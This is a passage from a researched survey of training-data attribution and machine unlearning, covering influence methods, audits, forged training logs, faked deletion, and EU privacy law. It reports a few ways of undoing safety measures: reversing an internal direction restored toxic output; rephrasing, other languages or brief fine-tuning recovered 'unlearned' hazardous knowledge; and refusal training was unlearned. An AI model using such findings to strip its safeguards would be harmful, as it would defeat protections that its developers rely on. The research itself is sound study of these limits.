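- A reflexive pronoun has to match its noun, so a boy hurts "himself", not "herself".

For each pattern, the researchers removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial parameters, on the filtered corpus. They then tested both on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and kept the pairs that only the first model got right. The removed sentences had probably taught the first model to get those pairs right.

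The last step was to see whether influence scores led back to those sentences. The researchers scored a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. They compared three methods: K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC; TrackStar, which uses a cheaper estimate of curvature; and GradSim, which ignores curvature. These are the results for the largest models, which have 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words):

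| Pattern | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the pattern | Pairs kept | K-FAC | TrackStar | GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

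The last three columns give the share of top-ten sentences that contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, the best attribution method found only about three in ten. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, found ten out of ten. It had an advantage because the researchers had defined that group by the presence of particular words.

They ran a similar experiment with facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. They removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned either half. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance, because sentences about any one fact were very rare. The filter for all the Common Corpus facts together removed only 0.6%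 of the sentences.

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the answer. For reflexive pronouns, an example would be "the boy hurt his knee", which also matches a pronoun to a noun. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it. Some of these may have helped the model. The Common Corpus model had learned 113 of the facts that its training data supported, and the model trained without the filtered sentences still got 61 of them right. Only retraining without the high-ranking sentences could show which ones helped.

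The percentages are approximate for other reasons too. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed, and the "anymore" result depends on only 33 pairs. When they checked the filter for "which" questions by hand, only 62% of the sentences it caught contained the pattern, and it missed 38% of all the sentences containing the pattern.

Even so, the results are good enough for inspection. A developer who reads ten sentences and finds three relevant ones has learned something about the model, though automatically deleting all ten would mostly remove sentences without the pattern, some of them useful. The experiment also supports comparing the wrong output with the right one. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", ranking by the difference in influence between the two worked much better than ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone. A developer investigating a mistake usually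 knows both outputs and can make this comparison.

### When the fault lies in a few words

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model less toxic by deleting the training documents with the most influence on toxic text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents with EK-FAC, and retrained without the top-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but also raised the model's perplexity by 21% and lowered its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

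The researchers then changed several parts of the method. They subtracted each document's influence on harmless text, because common words such as "the" had been scoring high. They scored individual tokens, kept those in the top 1%, and prioritized documents with many of them. They also included the token on either side of each, up to a total of 2% of the training data. Finally, they trained the model to give these tokens a lower probability instead of deleting them.

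To measure the result, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them. Across four models, the average of these scores fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For the smallest model, that share fell from 56% to 5.4%, with only a small rise in perplexity. For a model with about a billion parameters, perplexity rose substantially, from 17.8 to 23.0.

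The scores and the intervention changed along with the switch from documents to tokens, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Removing whole documents can also work better than the first experiment suggests. When Coalson and colleagues replaced documents that an ordinary toxicity classifier had flagged, the small model's average worst score fell by 39%. That is a larger drop than removing half the data by influence ranking produced, though the classifier had an advantage because it also measured the result. Much of the original problem may therefore have been a poor ranking.

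Training with the penalty also tests a different counterfactual from deleting the toxic tokens, because the model still sees them and learns to avoid them. In a one-billion-parameter model trained this way, the researchers found an internal direction associated with this avoidance, and reversing it made the model produce toxic text on every test prompt. The method is useful for a developer who wants less toxic output, but its success doesn't show that the selected tokens caused the original toxicity.

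Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test the mismatch between documents and tokens more clearly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a language model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents contained each answer. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

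Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to dilution. A standard document score averages over all tokens, although only a few may state the fact. Suppose five tokens in a 200-token document give the answer and score 10 each, while the rest score 0. The average is 5 × 10 / 200 = 0.25, so a loosely related document whose tokens all score 0.3 would rank higher. Averaging only the five highest-scoring tokens in each document gives 10 and 0.3, which puts the right document first.

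The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A token that the finished model predicts confidently therefore gets little credit, even if it is the one that taught the model the fact.

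In one test with distracting documents, a plain product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, log-odds gradients alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the invented datasets, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

These tests check whether a method finds documents that contain the answer. Yu and colleagues also retrained models without the top-ranked documents, using an existing collection of facts. At the largest number of removals, log-odds gradients increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, log-odds gradients and token selection together increased it from 30% to 46%. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. The log-odds correction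 for confident predictions therefore has better support than any fixed rule for choosing tokens. A developer should score the smallest unit that could plausibly contain the fault, then retrain to check whether changing that unit helps.

### Does past influence show which data will help next?

After finding the data behind an ability, a developer may be tempted to add more of the same. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that this doesn't follow. They separate five claims that a developer might make about data:

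| Question | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution estimates for a stated target and counterfactual | Whether the data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the content, with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the proposed property |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions checked on new evidence | Whether predicting attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
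| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose in future |

On this scheme, IF-Guide's large drop in toxicity is good evidence that its whole procedure helps, and weaker evidence for any explanation of why.

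The value of new data depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the training mixture and how much training remains. A developer can measure it by adding the data and training the model further. Wei and colleagues also use further training to measure sensitivity, but they leave an example out instead of adding data.

A source's past influence can differ from the value of adding more data like it, as the earlier example with near-copies A and B and a distinct source C shows. A model trained on A has gained 6 from it, but would gain nothing from adding B and 3 from adding C. A developer who chose more data like A because of its past influence would therefore add B and miss the gain from C. Data that had no influence in the past can also become useful later. An advanced mathematics text, for example, may teach a model nothing until it has learned algebra.

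Matlin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they cite some that support the distinction. In those experiments, carefully filtered text lost its advantage over unfiltered text after models had seen the filtered text repeatedly.

Past influence can still suggest what to try. Coalson and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to select toxic tokens, then fine-tuned a larger model, which had been trained on a different corpus, with a penalty on those tokens. The larger model's toxicity also fell sharply, with little effect on fluency. Scores from one model therefore helped to improve another, although the researchers penalised bad text and did not look for useful new text. A developer needs a separate test to measure how much a suggested change helps.

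A developer can run that test by copying the current checkpoint, then training one copy on the proposed data and the other on an equal amount of ordinary data. This test also needs several seeds. Matlin and colleagues also want attribution compared with ways of choosing data that take less compute, such as classifiers and perplexity scores, with the compute used for attribution counted in the budget. Nobody has yet run the full comparison they propose. Until someone does, a developer who only needs a better training set should first try simple tools like those in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

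## What must be shown to prove that a model has unlearned data?

A developer can debug a model using a ranking that contains false leads, but a hospital that has promised to remove a patient's record from a model needs stronger evidence. Erasing the record from storage does not remove its effect on the model's parameters, and training a new model without it may take too much computation. Machine unlearning instead tries to remove the record's effect from the trained model. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the remaining data the retain set.

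The usual standard is retraining equivalence, which requires an unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Because training is random, the standard compares two distributions of models. One comes from training on all the data many times and applying the unlearning procedure to each model. The other comes from training many times on the retain set alone. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical.

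Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, also give the looser version that most research uses. It resembles differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set O of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in O) + δ

P(retrained model is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in O) + δ

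Take δ = 0 and suppose that 20% of retrained models have some property, such as giving a patient's true diagnosis a probability above 0.9. The two conditions, applied to models with the property and to models without it, limit how common it can be among unlearned models:

| ε | e^ε | Unlearned models that may have the property | Best possible accuracy at telling an unlearned model from a retrained one |
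|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 18.1% to 22.1% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 0.13% to 99.5% | 99.3% |

The last column assumes that an observer sees one model, which is equally likely to be of either kind. With an ε of 0.1, the observer can do little better than chance at guessing which kind it is, while an ε of 5 guarantees almost nothing.

The δ allows for rare failures. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, a procedure could retrain properly 99 times in 100 and return the original model the other time.

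One way to unlearn data exactly is to train the new model without the forget set. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SISA, a method that splits the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model trained on its shard. With ten equal shards, that takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining them all, although the combined model may be less accurate than a single model trained on everything.

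### Why near-zero influence does not establish deletion

The condition covers every set of models, so it also covers every measurement. Any measurement with a threshold defines a set, such as all models whose loss on a certain sentence is below 2. If ε and δ are small, unlearning and retraining must produce similar proportions of models in that set, even if nobody thinks of the measurement until years later.

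Agreement on one measurement implies much less. In the earlier influence-function calculation, the training example moved the parameters in proportion to (0.2, 4). Its influence on an output with gradient (20, −1) would be 20 × 0.2 − 1 × 4 = 0, although the parameters had moved and other outputs had changed. Zero influence on that output therefore can't show that the example had no effect on the model.

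Accuracy is an even coarser measurement. Suppose a model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and a retrained model would give it 0.6. Both get the diagnosis right, so they have the same accuracy on this record, but anyone who sees the probabilities can tell the models apart.

Nobody can check every set of models directly when the models have millions of parameters, so researchers test consequences of the definition instead, as Georgiev and colleagues explain. A common test is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. If unlearning worked, the model should treat deleted examples like examples it never saw. Failing the test is evidence against unlearning. Passing is only weak evidence for it, because a classifier that answers at random treats all examples alike and would also pass.

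### Can the parameters prove that data are gone?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that full access to a model's parameters is not enough to establish whether it has unlearned data, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters.

Their argument starts with a single training step, which uses the average gradient of a batch. Suppose a batch contains the example that a user wants deleted, with a gradient of 4, and another example with a gradient of 2, so the average is 3. A batch without that example, with gradients of 5 and 1, also averages 3 and moves the parameter by the same amount. Someone who sees only the parameters before and after the step can't tell which batch produced the change.

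This creates a problem for training logs too. To prove how a model was made, its owner can save the parameters after every training step, together with the batch used. A verifier then recomputes each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, to allow for rounding differences between computers. A dishonest owner could keep the saved parameters but replace every batch that contains the deleted example with another that has nearly the same average gradient. The log would then show a model trained without the example, even though the owner had not changed the model.

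Thudi and colleagues prove that such forgeries become easier as batches grow, because large batches from the same source tend to produce nearly the same update. If σ² is the variance of a single example's update, the chance that a batch's average update differs from the overall mean by more than t is at most σ²/(b × t²), where b is the batch size. With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, that limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000.

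They also tried forging updates on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each forged step, they drew random batches without the deleted example and kept the one whose update was closest to the real one. With batches of 1,000, the forged parameters differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that the only auditable claim an owner can make is that they ran a particular procedure that outsiders can inspect.

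This argument rules out defining unlearning as having parameters that could have come from training without the example, because an owner could often do nothing and claim success. (ε, δ)-unlearning avoids this problem because it is a property of a procedure over many runs, and you can't tell from one set of parameters how often a procedure would produce them. Thudi and colleagues also argue that an owner could match even the distribution of saved parameters by manipulating which batches are used in training. This isn't ordinary random sampling, so a definition that specifies how training data is sampled would exclude it, but an auditor would still have to check that the owner followed the specification.

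*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found forged logs easier to detect than the first experiment suggested. The paper measured how much honest recomputation varies. For a similar digit network with batches of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. A forgery error of 10⁻⁶ is ten to a hundred times larger than these honest errors.

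When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times larger at a third. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier, and at the third level of precision the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. But training uses each example many times, and the forger has to replace it each time. Good substitutes are hard to find early in training, when the model's loss on the example is still high.

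Detecting a forged log depends on how much numerical error the verifier tolerates. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing on one graphics card. An honest log from another card can differ by as much as 10⁻⁶, so the verifier would reject it. They cite Baluta and colleagues, who would allow no error, but this requires the original hardware, software and random seeds. Better forgeries may also appear. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that exact forgery is computationally infeasible.

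Another defence, *zkUnlearner* (2025), uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an owner prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. A publicly verifiable random function chooses the batches, so the owner can't pick convenient ones. The system also flags remaining examples whose updates are suspiciously similar to those of the deleted data.

A valid proof of this kind shows that the owner ran the stated procedure, but not that the procedure removes the effect of the data. An owner could prove that it ran a method that leaves clear traces of the forget set.

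### An audit that guesses what a model has unlearned

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test procedures by trying to work out which data they deleted. Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and went as follows:

1. Set aside 4,500 photographs as candidates for deletion and keep 40,500 as the retain set.
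2. Choose half of the candidates at random and train a model on them together with the retain set. The other half play no part in training.
3. Run the unlearning procedure to delete the chosen half.
4. Look at the unlearned model's outputs and guess which candidates it saw and then deleted, and which it never saw. The auditor makes 3,000 guesses, half of each kind, and skips the least certain candidates.
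5. Repeat the process ten times and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

To make the guesses, the auditor runs training and unlearning 50 times with known choices. For each photograph, these runs give one distribution of the model's confidence when the photograph was deleted and another when it was never used. The auditor then checks which distribution better fits the confidence of the model under test. The auditor also knows the model's initial parameters and the order of the data, but not the other random choices.

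The conversion to ε relies on all the unlearned models having the same target, a model trained on the retain set alone. Whichever half the procedure deletes, the result should be within ε of that target. Any two results should therefore be within 2ε of each other, which limits how well anyone can guess which half was deleted.

The simplest case has two candidate batches, one deleted and one never used. The auditor can identify the deleted batch with probability at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right 95% of the time, then 2ε must be at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so ε is at least 1.47. The real audit also accounts for chance and gives bounds that hold with 95% confidence.

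Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested four kinds of procedure that had no valid guarantee for these networks. They ran the CIFAR-100 test once with randomly chosen candidates and once with candidates from mostly different classes than the retain set. They also tested a small language model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare characters. The lower bounds on ε were:

| Procedure | CIFAR-100, random candidates | CIFAR-100, mostly different classes | Shakespeare |
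|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating between the two | about 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| A one-off correction using gradients and curvature | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The size of a bound depends on the number of guesses. Many of the CIFAR-100 bounds are well above 50 or 60, but the auditor made only 100 guesses on Shakespeare, where even a perfect score would give a bound of about 34. The lower Shakespeare bounds therefore don't show that the text was safer. Under the audit's formula, a bound of 16 on Shakespeare corresponds to nearly nine correct guesses in ten, while a bound of 80 on CIFAR-100 corresponds to roughly two thirds of 3,000 guesses being correct. The CIFAR-100 result is overwhelming evidence that the forget set as a whole left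 traces, but it doesn't mean that an observer could be almost certain about any one photograph.

The CIFAR-100 results also show that low accuracy on deleted data can be misleading evidence of unlearning. When the candidates came from mostly different classes, the unlearned models classified only about 3% of the deleted photographs correctly, as would be expected of models that had hardly seen those classes. But the audit still gave bounds of 84 and 86 for two of the procedures.

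The correction based on gradients and curvature has a mathematical guarantee only when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and with random candidates the correction had the highest bound in the study. Adding more noise to the parameters lowered the bound from 142.5 to 0.20, but it also lowered accuracy on new photographs from 51% to 19%.

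Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited two procedures whose guarantees do apply to neural networks. Model clipping repeatedly limits the size of the parameters and adds noise. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier saved model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise at the end. The audit's bounds for both were very small, so it did not falsify their guarantees.

The audit didn't certify these procedures either. The auditor guessed about only six large batches, so even perfect guesses would give a lower bound on ε of no more than about 4. The bound for model clipping stayed near zero even when its settings guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, which is effectively no protection. The procedure may delete data much better than its guarantee requires, or the auditor may be too weak to detect what remains of the data. On simple convex problems, where the bound should be able to come closer to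 the guarantee, a guaranteed ε of 5 gave a bound of at most 1.45. The audit also assumes δ = 0, while these guarantees allow a small positive δ, so even a high bound would not strictly refute them.

A low bound proves little, because a procedure without guarantees can have a low bound on one dataset or forget set and a high one on another. Raising the loss on the forget set gave a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare and about 80 on CIFAR-100. One version of the alternating procedure had a bound of 0 for candidates from different classes and about 100 for random ones. An auditor who had tested only candidates from different classes might have approved it. Retraining equivalence has to hold for every forget set that users might ask to delete, so a certificate needs a proof about the procedure, as well as evidence that the proof's assumptions hold and that the owner ran the procedure.

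### Using attribution to predict the retrained model

Many unlearning procedures raise the loss on the forget set without a target for how high it should go. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Some deleted photographs resemble others in the retain set, so a model retrained without them would still classify them easily. Others are unusual, and a retrained model would get them wrong. If the procedure stops too early, the model still does better on some examples than a retrained model would. If it continues, the model does worse on others, and that difference is also a trace of deletion.

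Datamodel matching uses training-data attribution to supply the targets. It first trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula that predicts each output from the examples present. The predicted output after deletion is

predicted output = current output − sum of the attribution scores of the forget set

Suppose the model's margin on a photograph is 5.0, where the margin measures how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. If the three examples in the forget set have scores of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.1 for this photograph, the target is 5.0 − 1.7 = 3.3. The procedure then trains the model to bring its outputs close to such targets on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. Once the margin reaches 3.3, the training no longer pushes it lower.

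To evaluate the results, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins. For each input, they compared the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. If the margins of the retrained models follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, some possible scores are:

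| Mean margin of unlearned models | Standard deviation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the average is right but the unlearned models vary too little from run to run. Unlike the membership test, this metric would also detect a classifier that answers at random, because that classifier's margins would be very different from a retrained model's.

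Georgiev and colleagues first used the real outputs of a retrained model as the procedure's targets. On two image datasets, the procedure came close to matching retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training from scratch took more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. With targets predicted by attribution, the procedure worked nearly as well as with the real ones, and clearly better than earlier gradient-based procedures, some of which scored worse than leaving the model unchanged.

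The 5% figure excludes the computation needed for attribution. Georgiev and colleagues tested formulas fitted to between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, so retraining would take far less computation for a single request. The method makes sense only if the same formula serves many requests. TRAK, which needed a thousandth of the computation, gave worse results but still did better than the earlier procedures.

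As Georgiev and colleagues trained more models, the linear datamodeling score of their attributions kept rising, but gains in unlearning began to level off. They suggest this is because the score measures predictions for random subsets, while unlearning requires predictions for small forget sets whose members are often related. Each unlearning target is computed from a sum of attribution scores, so it can also be wrong when the forget set contains only one of two near-copies.

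Low divergence is strong evidence about the outputs that were measured, but it doesn't show that the model is fully equivalent to a retrained one. The metric examines one input at a time, so it can miss differences in how outputs vary together and differences inside the model. One version of the method leaves the parameters unchanged and subtracts the attribution scores from each output as the model produces it. Its outputs closely matched those of retrained models, even though the underlying model retained everything it had learned from the forget set.

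### What a provider can fake

That version was an honest experiment, but a dishonest provider could exploit the same gap between outputs and parameters. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions. To fake deleting a whole class, they retrained only the model's final layer and left its internal representations unchanged. To fake deleting particular examples, they recognised queries about those examples and replied with outputs copied from similar examples that the model had never seen. Output-based checks usually accepted both as successful unlearning.

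Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal representations of the original and unlearned models to find changes that affect the forget set more than similar examples in the retain set. This method rejected nearly all of the deceptions, but the changes it finds may not be the ones that retraining would have caused. It also assumes that the provider submits the model it really uses and doesn't tamper with the representations.

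Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters or training process. They point out that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a provider can publish only the favourable results. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the tests in advance and drawing the forget sets at random.

### When nobody can retrain the model

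For large language models, there is often no retrained model to compare with. Many unlearning procedures for these models use only gradients from the forget set, because going through the retain set again would take too long. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that such procedures can't guarantee a model equivalent to a retrained one when the original was trained in stages, as most language models are.

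Raising the loss on the forget set can drive apart two models that were trained on the same datasets in different orders. In the linear models that Yu and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies part of the difference between the two by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1 and that part starts at 0.01, it reaches about 1.17 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model. The argument is weaker for short runs if each model is compared with one retrained in its own stage order, because the two retrained models could also differ.

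Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that taught it to refuse certain requests, and then tried to unlearn that dataset. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the safety dataset came first and by 2.9 when it came last. They did not compare these models with retrained ones, so the experiment shows that the result depends on training order, but not which order gives the better result. Their proof does not cover procedures that also use the retain set, such as datamodel matching.

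One response is to define unlearning more loosely, for instance to mean that the model no longer reveals certain content when tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", objects that this makes it unclear which guarantee a developer is offering. It accepts that few developers can retrain a frontier model, but argues that those who can't should name and justify the substitute they use for comparison, or describe the result as non-disclosure.

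## Does retraining without the data give people what they wanted from deletion?

Exact unlearning can still disappoint the person who asked for it. Suppose Maria's phone number appears on her own web page, A, and on her tennis club's page, B. A chatbot trained on both gives the number to anyone who asks, so Maria asks the developer to delete her page. The developer retrains the model from scratch without A, which satisfies retraining equivalence. But as with the near-copies in the earlier example, removing A alone doesn't help, because the new chatbot learns the number from B and still gives it out.

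The developer could instead keep the old model and add a filter that blocks any reply containing the number. Users would no longer see it, but Maria's page would still affect the parameters, and anyone who obtained the parameters could run the model without the filter. The filter helps Maria more than the perfect deletion does if she wants privacy, but only retraining helps if she objects to the company using her page at all.

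### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls these two aims removal and suppression. Removal means producing a model that particular training examples never influenced. Suppression means making certain content less likely to reach users, by training the model further to avoid it or by adding filters around the model. The paper points out that most "unlearning" methods for generative AI are suppression methods.

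Information can survive the removal of its source because other examples may contain it. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, without any unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. But the pictures included people's own photographs, some of which showed the character, so the model can still draw him.

A model can also work out information that no remaining example states. It may infer somebody's health status by combining what it learned about similar people with an address or other details that a user types in. Users can also supply the deleted information themselves, and the model can then reason about it as if the developer had deleted nothing.

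Making the forget set larger helps only up to a point. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the model would also lose the ability to draw many other things.

In privacy complaints, removal suits someone who never consented to the use of their data, while suppression suits someone who fears exposure. The two can conflict, because the developer may have to keep Maria's number so that a filter can recognise it and stop the chatbot from giving it out. Removal also requires someone to decide which data belongs to a person. A request to delete pictures of one woman might or might not cover family photographs, or street scenes with her in the background.

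In copyright cases, US courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in a work, and no program can reliably make that judgement. Suppressing everything that resembles Mickey Mouse could also block parodies and other cartoon mice, which may be lawful.

A company accused of copying might also defend itself by retraining without the artist's picture, showing that the new model draws much the same thing, and arguing that the picture made no difference. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the training data may still contain copies of the picture or works derived from it. The company would then have measured only the effect of removing the picture while leaving those in. If one retrained model draws something different, the cause may be training randomness rather than the missing picture, so the artist would need to compare many runs before claiming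 that the picture mattered.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to remove. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are obvious candidates for deletion, but a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and deleting all of that would be excessive. Suppression can also be undone. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on unrelated, harmless data restored abilities in dangerous biology that a model had supposedly unlearned. Even a method that worked perfectly would control only the model, and a user who already has a recipe may need help with just one innocent-looking step.

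### Which methods deserve the name "unlearning"?

*Position* argues that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim to produce a model equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Methods with other aims would go by names such as suppression, editing or alignment.

Many tests count unlearning as successful when a model stops giving the right answers about the forget set, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. But a model retrained without that set might still answer 30% of the questions correctly from what it learned elsewhere. Then an unlearned model that answers 28% correctly is closer to the retrained model than one that answers none.

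Two of the four benchmarks that the paper examines, TOFU and MUSE, include a retrained model, but MUSE doesn't use it for every score, and some later studies that used TOFU left out the comparison. The other two, RWKU and WMDP, have no retrained model. WMDP, for example, tests whether a model correctly answers fewer multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. That can be a useful test of suppression, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because people can often recover "forgotten" answers by rephrasing the question, asking in another language or briefly fine-tuning the model.

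Training data can also improve a model's general abilities. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical solutions it had no permission to use, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company then blocks answers to the original problems, the model passes a simple test of deletion but keeps most of the improvement. Under retraining equivalence, the model could be only as good at mathematics as one retrained without the solutions.

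The opposing view is that removal driven by policy should also count as unlearning. A developer who stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions, or from discussing a particular person, has made it "forget" something in the ordinary sense. These methods meet real needs, and many work without access to the training data. *Position* grants that the aims are worthwhile but argues that they depend on someone choosing what the model should do. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Retraining, by contrast, determines how the model should behave once someone has specified a forget set.

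That contrast is less sharp than it looks, because choosing the forget set also takes judgement, as the family photographs show. But an auditor can compare a deletion claim with a retrained model, whereas a policy claim can only be checked against the policy itself. The paper also accepts, as a compromise, keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", as long as each one comes with a stated guarantee and suitable tests. This seems sufficient, since a person asking for deletion needs to know what is guaranteed more than what it is called.

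### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data on grounds that include withdrawn consent and unlawful use. There are exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. The article clearly covers stored data, but it doesn't mention models or outputs, and Bogen and colleagues note that its application to trained models is still disputed.

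The right concerns information about a person, so it isn't limited to one file. If the developer holds copies of both web pages, Maria's request could cover her number in each. The forget set would then include both A and B, and retraining would be much more likely to give her what she wanted.

The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted suppression. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which it required Google to hide certain results from searches for a person's name within the EU. The ruling concerned outputs and did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information.

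*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, covers stored data, models and outputs. The board considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It treats a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data about anyone in the training set, either by extracting it from the model or by asking the model questions. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use.

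If a company used data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if proportionate. They may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. The EDPB lists output filters and attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data after training among extra safeguards, which can count in a company's favour when regulators weigh its interests against people's rights. It warns against confusing these safeguards with what the law already requires.

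The anonymity test differs from retraining equivalence. A model retrained without A would fail the anonymity test if people could still extract Maria's number, which the model had learned from B's contribution. A model would pass if it had learned some grammar from Maria's page but nothing about her or anyone else that people could extract, even though the page had affected its parameters.

A newer proposal from the European Commission, part of its Digital Omnibus package, would make suppression a fallback for removing sensitive personal data, such as health information. Under the draft, which the Council of European Dentists quotes in a policy document (CED, 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, then remove any that they found in their datasets or models. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from producing outputs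 or reaching third parties.

The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation that removal may be disproportionate when it "would require re-engineering" the model. That could make suppression the usual result for large language models. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would let sensitive data stay in AI systems. The amendment was still a proposal in June 2026. That month, *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommended requiring avoidance, removal and protection throughout a system's life.

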